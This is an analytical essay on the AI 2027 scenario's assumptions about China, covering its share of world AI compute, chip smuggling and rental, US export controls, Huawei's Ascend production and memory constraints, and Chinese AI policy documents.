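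Zakaria doubts that China can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. The delays should matter little when the whole run takes place inside one foreign data centre, and Carnegie's report that ByteDance and Alibaba train models abroad suggests that delays do not stop them. One of Zakaria's readers argued that Chinese limits on sending user data overseas are the bigger obstacle. Rented chips would still be of little use to AI 2027's guarded zone at Tianwan, because the chips are in other countries and their owners can cut off access.

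### Working out the share

Epoch's median estimate of China's smuggled chips is roughly a third of the country's total, which makes the total about 2 million H100-equivalents. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025, so China owned about a tenth. In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world stock would grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 18 million at the end of 2025 and 100 million at the end of 2027. His forecast of the world total has been fairly accurate so far.

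The range for China's total comes from adding the 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled chips to its legal and home-designed chips, which Epoch's figures imply numbered about 1.2 million. Multiplying both ends of the smuggling range by three would give 0.9 to 4.8 million, but that wrongly assumes that the number of legal and home-designed chips rises with smuggling.

| What the count includes (end of 2025) | China's H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
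|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-designed chips | 1.2 million | 6% |
| With smuggled chips, low end | 1.5 million | 7% |
| With smuggled chips, median | 1.9 million | 9% |
| With smuggled chips, high end | 2.8 million | 14% |
| Median, with 0.67 to 1.03 million rented | 2.5 to 2.9 million | 13 to 14% |

Dean's supplement puts Chinese users' share of the world's AI compute at 14% in late 2024. A count by use at the end of 2025 gives almost the same share. The story's 12% is a little high for ownership and a little low for use, but both differences are within the uncertainty about smuggling, which alone gives a range of 11 to 19% for the share by use.

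The choice of unit can move China's share as much as smuggling does, so figures of 5% and 15% may describe the same chips. Dean's cutoff of a quarter of an H100, applied strictly to Zakaria's list, excludes the H20 and the chips of most of Huawei's Chinese rivals. That removes about 380,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the chips inside China, and leaves the country with 7% of the world's total. Measuring by electricity raises the share. Europe 2031, a separate scenario that draws on Dean's forecast, puts China at about 5% of the world's compute in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. The 5% probably leaves out most of the smuggled chips, since it is close to the share of legal and Chinese-designed chips alone.

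### Purchases in 2026

A country's share of new chips can fall sharply within a year, even though its share of existing chips changes slowly. Grunewald forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so his central forecast equals about 800,000 H100s. He expected about 60% of this compute to come from legal imports of the H200, which has the same processing power as an H100 and more memory. Huawei would supply about 25%, and the rest would come from smuggled chips and Huawei chips that foreign factories made for proxies.

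The legal imports were slow to arrive. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department issued the rule in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including third-party testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half of what American customers receive. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, according to the newsletter AI Central. Washington required the chips to stay in China, but Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* explains that many Chinese commentators feared the H200 would make China dependent on a supplier that Washington could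 cut off at will.

Some H200s reached China later in the year. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and said in November that it had stopped shipping them. At $25,000 to $40,000 each (the higher figure is Dean's and includes the server), that is 60,000 to 96,000 chips, compared with the roughly 480,000 that Grunewald's forecast implied.

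Reuters reported that another 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not allow large-scale imports. They would be worth at least $15 billion, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of them as sales in that quarter. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a count of American exports to China could include 600,000 chips that no mainland company is using. If Beijing let them in, mainland China's stock would immediately grow by about 30%.

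Without the H200, the other channels in Grunewald's forecast add up to 320,000 H100-equivalents. The chips that Nvidia did sell bring the year's total to about 400,000, which is half his central forecast and near the bottom of his range. Smuggling may have made up part of the shortfall. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* (2026) describes buyers turning to illegal sellers when legal imports stalled. C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses trade and corporate records, found that universities and research institutes in China probably acquired restricted chips directly.

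Even 800,000 would be a small part of the 25 million H100-equivalents of new chips that Dean expects worldwide in 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. Allowing sales of the B30A, a more powerful chip than the H200, would reduce that to less than four times as much. The share of the world's AI compute that China owns therefore probably fell from about 9% at the end of 2025 to 5 or 6% at the end of 2026. To keep using 12% of the world's AI compute, Chinese companies would have had to more than double the amount they rent.

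### Export controls at the end of 2026

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to rented advanced chips. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that it will give a Chinese company more than 12 million points of compute on the American government's scale of processing performance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, roughly a fiftieth of the size of Tencent's Japanese deal.

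The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. Data centres that already rent to Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That gives them until mid-February 2027.

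It is too early to know how well the rule will work. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside its authority and had asked Congress for a law to change that, so WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the new rule as an expansion of that authority. BIS now says that renting to China has been illegal since 2023, a claim that the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) finds surprising. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures. The US government could also grant licences freely, as it did for the H200.

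The forecast loss of revenue suggests that the rule matters a great deal. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 to 62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Even at $40,000 per H100-equivalent, $44 billion would buy 1.1 million of them, about as many as Zakaria thinks Chinese companies were renting in total. Some of the loss would come from customers in the five countries who have nothing to do with China. Nvidia expects no loss, because other buyers are waiting for the chips. In that case, the rule would shift compute from Chinese users to their competitors.

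AI 2027 assumes that American enforcement stays weak. That was a fair description until late 2026, but the scenario depends on it staying true for another year. In the scenario, China has 5 million H100-equivalents at Tianwan in August 2027, 60% of a national total of about 8.3 million. Zakaria's figure for the end of 2025 is 2.8 million, including rented chips. To reach the scenario's total, China would have to add 5.5 million in 20 months, and at the pace of 2026 it will not come close. A large loosening of export controls might close the gap. Three million H200s in a year would give China more compute than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

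### The argument that compute decides the race

Many readers told the AI Futures Project that its scenario underrated China. The project replied in *Why America Wins* that Chinese talent, infrastructure and companies are impressive, "but in the end, it all comes down to compute." It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expects these shares to change little through 2027. The Institute for Progress also puts roughly 75% of the world's AI compute in the United States.

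A fivefold advantage seems too large for a lag of only three to six months, and the post attributes the mismatch to how scattered the chips are. Google has about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI between 5 and 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China puts 10 of its 15 percentage points into one national project and the leading American company holds 15 to 20, the American lead shrinks to 1.5 to 2 times. The post calls this estimate cautious because it assumes that China pools its chips quickly and almost completely, that American companies hardly pool theirs, and that Washington keeps enforcing its controls badly.

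The post then takes up the ways in which China might make up for a shortage of chips:

- **Its own chips.** China will not make enough of them to matter by 2027. Epoch's estimate that Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made memory, in Epoch AI's later work, points the same way.
- **Electricity.** China has much more to spare, but a country needs power only for the chips it has, and the United States can probably find enough for its own until 2028.
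- **Talent.** Ideas leak between companies and countries too quickly for either side to keep a large lead in know-how. If there is a gap, the post thinks the United States is ahead, since it recruits from the whole world. And researchers need compute to test their ideas, so more researchers with the same chips add less than one might expect.

The AI Futures Project also concludes that the United States could hold a strong lead until 2035 and beyond with better export enforcement, but that its lead would shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement keeps failing. It calls for a few hundred million dollars more for enforcement, though it would prefer that the United States and China agree to stop racing.

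### Testing it against the critics

The efficiency objection can be tested against the measured lag. Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4 times a year, and AI 2027 attributes half of AI progress to compute. If two companies have equally good algorithms and one has r times as much compute, the weaker one trails by about

ln(r) ÷ (2 × ln 3.4) years.

A fivefold gap in compute implies a lag of eight months, and a tenfold gap implies eleven. DeepSeek has barely 1% of the world's compute and OpenAI has 5 to 10%, so DeepSeek should trail by eight to eleven months. In the government tests, leading Chinese models trailed by four to eight months. Chinese labs do somewhat better than expected from their chips, as the critics say, but this calculation is crude. Better algorithms could explain the difference, but so could distillation, published research or uncounted rented chips.

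The post's reply about DeepSeek is weaker. It contrasts early reports that DeepSeek's model cost $6 million to train with a later estimate of $1.6 billion. The first figure probably covers one training run and the second all the company's servers, so the second does not refute the claim that training was efficient. The post also predicted that such successes would become rarer as export controls took effect. A year later, Chinese companies were still releasing models within months of the best American ones.

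The post overstates its case on talent. The AI Futures Project models a lab whose research workforce grows a thousandfold, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers, and finds that progress speeds up only 25 times. It concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent "barely even registers". But 25 is about 1,000 raised to the power of 0.47. If that relationship also holds for small increases, twice as many researchers would speed up algorithmic progress 1.4 times, and four times as many would speed it up 1.9 times, which is enough to matter.

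Having more researchers would not make up for China's lack of compute as things stand. If doubling both researchers and compute doubles the speed of research, a country with four times the researchers and a fifth of the compute would improve its algorithms about 0.8 times as fast as its rival. If China pooled its chips and reached half the compute of the leading American company, the same researchers would make it about 1.3 times as fast. With only twice the researchers, the two would be about level. The argument that compute outweighs talent therefore holds while China's chips are scattered, but it is much weaker if China pools them, as AI 2027 describes. The post also supports its argument with OpenAI's spending, which is six times as high on compute as on staff. If those shares reflect what each contributes, four times the researchers would add only about 20% to the speed of research.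 But much of that compute serves customers, so the comparison probably understates what researchers add.

No one knows whether China has a talent advantage of that size. China graduates twice as many science and engineering PhDs as the United States, but American labs also hire from abroad. A commenter under the post asked whether the Trump administration's deportations would drive some foreign researchers elsewhere. That is a fair worry, but the effect is hard to measure.

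Critics who stress electricity have the weakest case for 2027. *Experts" wrong again*, by the newsletter writer kdwalmsley, does not discuss AI 2027, but argues that cheap power in the west of the country and efficient open models let China sell AI services at the lowest cost in the world. That may be true, and it may earn Chinese companies a lot of money, but it does not give them more chips for training. Dean expects American AI data centres to need about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027, around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity, which is a lot to connect in a short time. But with five times China's compute, the United States would have to leave four-fifths of its chips without power to fall to China's level.

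Electricity and domestically made chips matter more the longer the race lasts. The AI Futures Project accepts this and agrees that China will be in a strong position if rapid AI progress comes only in the 2030s.

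## Judging how fast China can make its own AI chips

AI 2027's argument about compute assumes that China cannot soon replace the chips that export controls keep out. Dean expects Chinese factories to make AI chips in large quantities by 2027, but about three years behind Nvidia's in quality, and the AI Futures Project thinks they will come too slowly to matter by then. Quality and quantity need separate checks, because a country can make up for older chips by having more of them. Dean's supplement gives little help with either, because his production forecast follows TSMC and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix and assumes that the rest of the market will show similar trends. He mentions China's factories only briefly, when dividing the world's chips among their owners.

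Most of the evidence concerns Huawei, the telecoms company that designs the Ascend chips and has the largest market share in China of any domestic designer. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures the processors, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is beginning to supply the memory.

### Lithography and wafers

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses an older type and gets finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower, costs more and makes errors more likely. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest generation of chips.

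Epoch AI expects TSMC's process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser than its current one, and China's own advanced lithography machines probably won't be ready until after 2030. The date for those machines is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it is the most important one to track because a working Chinese machine would remove the limit on everything else SMIC does. Huawei has set up a company called SiCarrier to build chipmaking tools, according to The Decoder.

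China has enough wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into dies. In 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000.

A rough calculation suggests that Huawei needs far fewer wafers. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Assume for simplicity that all of them are the new Ascend 950, which contains two dies of about 400 square millimetres. A standard wafer holds about 140 such dies. If half of them fail, each wafer yields 35 chips, and 1.5 million chips take about 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month. Tom's Hardware points out that Huawei's AI chips have to share SMIC's lines with its phone processors and with chips from Cambricon, a rival designer that wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. But Huawei is also building its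 own factories.

### Yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield below 50% in 2025 for 7-nanometre-class chips, compared with 90% at TSMC. Defects are spread fairly evenly over a wafer, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially as the die gets bigger. In Epoch AI's example, a process with a 70% yield on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a yield of only 12% on an 800-square-millimetre die. The same rule gives 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres and 35% for one of 400 square millimetres.

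Those last two sizes are the dies in Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, and in the Ascend 950. Moving to smaller dies roughly doubled the share of silicon that Huawei could use, but it made the chip weaker. By Epoch's conversion, the 910C is equivalent to about three-quarters of an H100 and the 950 to only half. Huawei's raw processing power per chip thus fell when it had to depend on SMIC instead of TSMC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes small dies, combined through advanced packaging, as a route to reasonable yields and large volumes, so the loss may have been worth it.

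Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished chip, while TSMC needs about three for comparable processes. In AI 2027, the zone at Tianwan has 5 million H100-equivalents in August 2027. At that pace, any Ascend chips among them would have to come from wafers that SMIC started by the end of 2026.

### Memory

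High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the market. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI bases its estimate of Huawei's production that year on where the memory comes from.

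| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The last column multiplies Epoch's chip counts by each chip's computing power, and the sum is close to Epoch's total of 880,000. Nvidia's 2026 output is about 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute. Only about a seventh of Huawei's total uses Chinese HBM. Huawei had planned to make about 600,000 910C chips for the year, according to the Bloomberg report in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, but Epoch thinks the remaining foreign memory was enough for only 430,000.

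Huawei designed the 950PR to cope with the HBM shortage. When a model answers a user, it first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic and fairly little memory traffic. It then writes the answer piece by piece and has to fetch its weights from memory again for each piece. The 950PR can do the reading with slow memory, so Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT, which does the writing and can also train models.

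The estimate that China owned 5 or 6% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026 relied on a forecast for Huawei. Epoch's figure of 880,000 is also about four times that forecast. Using Epoch's figure would put China's share between 6 and 7%.

Prices confirm that memory is short. In September 2026, Huawei raised the asking price of the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50% more than it had quoted customers less than two months earlier. Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio*, an Argentine article based on Reuters reporting, adds that Chinese chipmakers buy HBM on the grey market at several times the normal price. Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At $37,000, it offers about half as much, and the B300's advantage in arithmetic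 per dollar grows from 3.4 times to more than six.

Analysts disagree about how good Chinese HBM is. Epoch puts it two generations behind the best, while Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts it one behind and says that CXMT is already shipping the equivalent of what SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. Huawei says it has its own HBM designs but has not said where or how they are made. At a chip conference in 2027, it will present a new design whose data path is twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) notes that so far only the conference programme describes this design. It bonds whole wafers together, which may lower yields.

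According to SemiAnalysis figures used by Epoch AI, CXMT will be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Even so, Epoch expects Chinese memory to support only about 1 million H100-equivalents of Ascend chips in 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11% of Nvidia's.

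### Packaging and the three-year lag

Packaging joins several dies and their memory into one unit. China is good at it, since foreign chip companies have sent this work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. Huawei promises to double the computing power of its chips with each of the next two generations, up to the Ascend 970 in 2028. SMIC's process will hardly improve in that time, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Either way, a defect wastes more, because one failed part can ruin the whole package. TSMC is also enlarging its packages for Nvidia.

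In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack two or more layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. China can still import most of the necessary tools. Besi, a Dutch company that makes machines for this kind of bonding, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Huawei reports that stacking raised the density of its 2026 phone chip by 54%, but AI chips are much harder to stack because their dies are larger. At the yields in Epoch's example, about half of all stacks made from two phone dies would work, compared with one or two in a hundred made from two 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend AI chip for 2030, and Nvidia expects to stack its own chips in 2028.

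Huawei's published plans provide a check on Dean's figure of three years. The Ascend 960DT, which Huawei brought forward to the first quarter of 2027, should do 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. That matches the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so Huawei trails by more than four years in arithmetic speed. The 960DT's planned memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second is higher than that of Nvidia's B200 from late 2024, so the lag in bandwidth would be about two years. Three years is a fair summary of the two, provided Huawei gets the memory it is counting on. Epoch, which gives more weight to arithmetic speed, expects a lag of three to four years until at least 2030.

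### CloudMatrix 384 and its successors

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. In April 2025, a week after AI 2027 came out, Huawei announced CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks closely enough to work together on one task. Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack. Some readers took CloudMatrix as proof that Dean should have modelled Chinese production.

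The table compares the two systems, using chip speeds from Blablová and Rahman and die sizes from Epoch AI.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 289 quadrillion | 162 quadrillion | 1.8 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Area of processor dies, square metres | 0.51 | 0.12 | 4.2 |
| Stacks of HBM | 3,072 | 576 | 5.3 |

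Huawei's system is therefore faster on paper, but it uses about 2.3 times as much processor silicon (4.2 ÷ 1.8) for the same arithmetic and 2.5 times as many memory stacks for the same bandwidth. The AI Futures Project, drawing on SemiAnalysis's work, puts both ratios at about two and infers that the system costs about twice as much to make. It adds that Chinese companies spend about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, so they cannot easily afford the difference.

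CloudMatrix shows that Huawei can design a system to rival Nvidia's, but it doesn't show that China can manufacture one. A teardown of Huawei's 910C chip found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The AI Futures Project expects the extra cost to grow if Huawei has to use SMIC and CXMT instead.

The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD is supposed to link up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs, and Huawei plans one with 15,488 chips for late 2027. Epoch's production estimate implies that Huawei could build at most 39 of the 8,192-chip systems in 2026. In July 2026 Huawei showed a version with 1,024 chips. In September it said SuperPoDs were in large-scale commercial use, without giving their size, and admitted it could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

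The SuperPoD's size also creates a problem that CloudMatrix did not have. In CloudMatrix, all 384 chips can exchange data at full speed at once. In the SuperPoD, Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system, so data that travels far passes through shared links that can become congested. This should matter less for models that spread their parts over many chips and exchange many tiny messages, as many recent ones do. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that critics should judge Huawei by whole systems, not single chips. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei competes best on whole systems, but Huawei does not publish the internal bandwidth figures needed to judge how well its largest ones work.

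An Ascend data centre that Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia gives a better idea of how much power and money the approach takes. Using satellite images and company disclosures, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. That is about 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly three times Dean's world averages for 2025. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. AI 2027's zone at Tianwan has 2 million H100-equivalents in February 2027, about 25 times Horinger's capacity. With the same chips as Horinger, it would need more than 4 gigawatts, twice the power it has in the story.

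### Which models run on Chinese chips

Outsiders can rarely tell from a finished model which chips trained it, so they mostly rely on what companies say. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, in January 2024.

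Companies have made larger claims since. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Baidu continued training a model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips, and that Ant Group trained its Ling model on a mixture of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips. Continuing to train an existing model takes less compute than building one from scratch, and Ant's mixture was not entirely Chinese. In the largest claim, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters, or weights, on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of that claim as an open question.

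The best-documented failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI recounts that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Much of the trouble with Ascend is in the software. Developers describe Huawei's programming tools as unstable and poorly documented, while Nvidia has refined its own for more than 15 years. Chinese labs could improve Huawei's tools by using them heavily and reporting what breaks, which is how Nvidia's got better. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to start training on its Ascend 950DT chip in 2027.

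The evidence that Chinese chips can run finished models is much stronger, partly because customers can use the service. SiliconFlow offered DeepSeek's R1 on Huawei's cloud within weeks of its release in early 2025, and DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp worked on Ascend and Cambricon chips from its first day. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

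This division of labour weakens the claim that Chinese chips cannot matter by 2027. Every Ascend that serves users frees an Nvidia chip for training, and ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to split their work this way. If Epoch's estimate is right, Huawei also supplied most of the compute China added in 2026. The AI Futures Project's view of the gap between the countries is better supported. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 4 million chips in 2027, far more than most forecasts, and still estimated its output at 2% of Nvidia's.

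### When China could become self-sufficient

The AI Futures Project expects China to have a fully domestic chip supply chain no earlier than 2030, or between 2035 and 2040 if the United States and its allies strictly enforce controls on chipmaking equipment and parts. Other sources give earlier dates. Wccftech's *China Is Expected to Significantly Increase AI Chip Production* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report, describes a Chinese aim of "100% self-sufficiency" by 2027. Futurum expects China's memory industry to be independent in 2027 or 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gives no date, but argues that export controls can at best slow Huawei and SMIC. It also reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, sounded more optimistic about domestic chips when he met Xi Jinping in February 2025.

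Much of this dispute is about what self-sufficiency means. It could mean buying no foreign AI chips, and China may have little choice about that in 2027 because Nvidia's licensed sales stopped in November 2026. But China could still have far too few chips. The AI Futures Project uses the term to mean that China can carry out every step of production itself, which depends on lithography. Matching American output is harder still, and the race in AI 2027 would require it.

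Epoch AI's most optimistic case for 2030 gives a sense of how much harder this would be. It assumes that China greatly expands its memory factories and devotes 30% of them to HBM, which would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. If Huawei gets about two-thirds of China's HBM, as Epoch assumes for 2028, all Chinese designers together would make about 18 to 28 million. If 80% of those went to one national project, as most new chips do in AI 2027, the project would get about 14 to 22 million. Epoch expects Nvidia to make about 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and Dean gives Nvidia about 60% of the market, so an American company that got a fifth of all non-Chinese output would have about 33 million.

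On these figures, the Chinese project would get 45 to 67% as many new chips as its rival in 2030, about the ratio that AI 2027 gives DeepCent in February 2027. But this comparison assumes that American output stays at its 2028 level for two years. If American output doubled in each of those years, the Chinese project would get 11 to 17% as many.

China is therefore unlikely to erase the American lead by 2030 with home-made chips alone, and would also need large imports or smuggling. The AI Futures Project's concession about the 2030s is better supported for the middle of that decade, when Chinese lithography machines and stacked Ascend chips might both be in use.

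The claim about chips therefore depends on the forecast of when AI starts to speed up its own development. If that happens in 2027 or 2028, as in the story, SMIC and CXMT have no time to change the outcome. But the authors' median dates already ran as late as 2030, and a further delay of two or three years would put the decisive period after the date when Epoch thinks China could have its own advanced lithography. The argument that compute favours the United States would then need new evidence.

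## Reading what China's leaders want from AI

China's chip supply limits what its leaders can do with AI, but AI 2027 also makes a claim about what they want. In the story's mid-2026, hawks win over a General Secretary who distrusts software companies, and he "finally commits fully" to an AI push. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that the party was already trying hard to speed up its chip industry, so the change they forecast concerns AI companies and general AI, not technology as a whole.

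Outsiders cannot check what the hawks told Xi Jinping, but they can look for signs that he kept his distance from software companies until 2026, that the leadership then came to see general AI as close and decisive, and that it committed the country's resources to reaching it first. Each of these needs separate evidence, because a government can favour its AI companies and spend heavily on AI without expecting general AI.

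### How much authority each text has

The party and the government publish a great deal about AI, and the Five-Year Plan has the most authority. The party's Central Committee recommends its contents and the legislature passes it. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a close reading of the newest plan's AI content, says these plans shape budgets, regulation and officials' incentives for years. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* adds that the plans' goals usually count towards the promotion of provincial leaders.

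Xi's speeches matter about as much, but the public mostly gets them as summaries from the state news agency Xinhua, which contain what the party wanted people to read. Opinions from the State Council, China's cabinet, rank next and go to every ministry and province. Ministries' plans for single industries rank below those. Company statements show what a company wants, or what it thinks investors and officials want to hear. Outside commentary comes last because it mostly interprets the other texts.

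All of this evidence is public, so a secret programme would not appear in it. But in the scenario, China's leaders redirect most of the country's new chips and merge its best research teams. Thousands of people in companies, ministries and provinces would have to know, so a full commitment would probably leave some public trace.

### What the texts of 2025 and 2026 order

On 25 April 2025, three weeks after AI 2027 came out, Xi chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials. The Politburo holds such a session about every six weeks, and its last one on AI was in October 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told officials to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". He wanted breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software, with companies leading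 the innovation.

Xi clearly sees a competition. He spoke of winning "superiority" in AI, and the state newspaper China Daily put the words "first-mover advantage" above its English report, *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025). He also called for using China's system for mobilising resources nationwide, the phrase that comes closest to AI 2027's picture of a national push. But the core technologies he named for concentrated effort were chips and basic software, and Xinhua's summary contains nothing about general AI or superintelligence.

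In August 2025 the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as "AI Plus", turned the same priorities into orders. It directs officials to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It calls for more than 70% of relevant users to have AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, though it expresses these targets as a "penetration rate" and does not explain how to measure it. The South China Morning Post observed that the directive stops short of pursuing general AI, but that its emphasis on basic capabilities points to ambitions beyond immediate applications. The directive also calls for progress on very large computing clusters and for research on several technical routes at once.

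Ministries then filled in the details. In *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, officials plan to choose 1,000 benchmark companies. They also want three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing, plus specialised models for every industrial sector. *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025), by the National Development and Reform Commission and the National Energy Administration, extends the policy to energy. Plans like these deal with production lines and power grids, and contain very little about a race towards general AI.

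China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. The plan is the best single piece of evidence of where the leadership was heading, because it came only a few months before the General Secretary commits to a major AI push in AI 2027. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an English translation, has three chapters on computing, data and AI. They repeat much of AI Plus, in places almost word for word, and add a clause about "exploring pathways towards general AI". The table compares the plan with the two earlier texts.

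| Text | Main orders on AI | Money and other support | General AI or superintelligence | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | Self-reliance in chips and software; wide application | Fiscal, tax and procurement policy; no sums | Neither | Common frameworks "at an early date" |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | AI in six fields, with targets for 2027 and 2030 | More state funding and long-term capital; no sums | Neither | The United Nations as the main channel |
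| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | AI Plus again; more computing power; studies of very large clusters | State purchases of computing services; no sums in the AI chapters | One clause on general AI | A World AI Cooperation Organization |

In AI 2027, the zone at Tianwan already has the power for a record-sized cluster by mid-2026. In March 2026 the real Chinese government was still ordering studies of whether and how to build very large clusters, and it wanted the market to build and run most computing infrastructure. If the studies were more than a formality, China was well behind the scenario's schedule.

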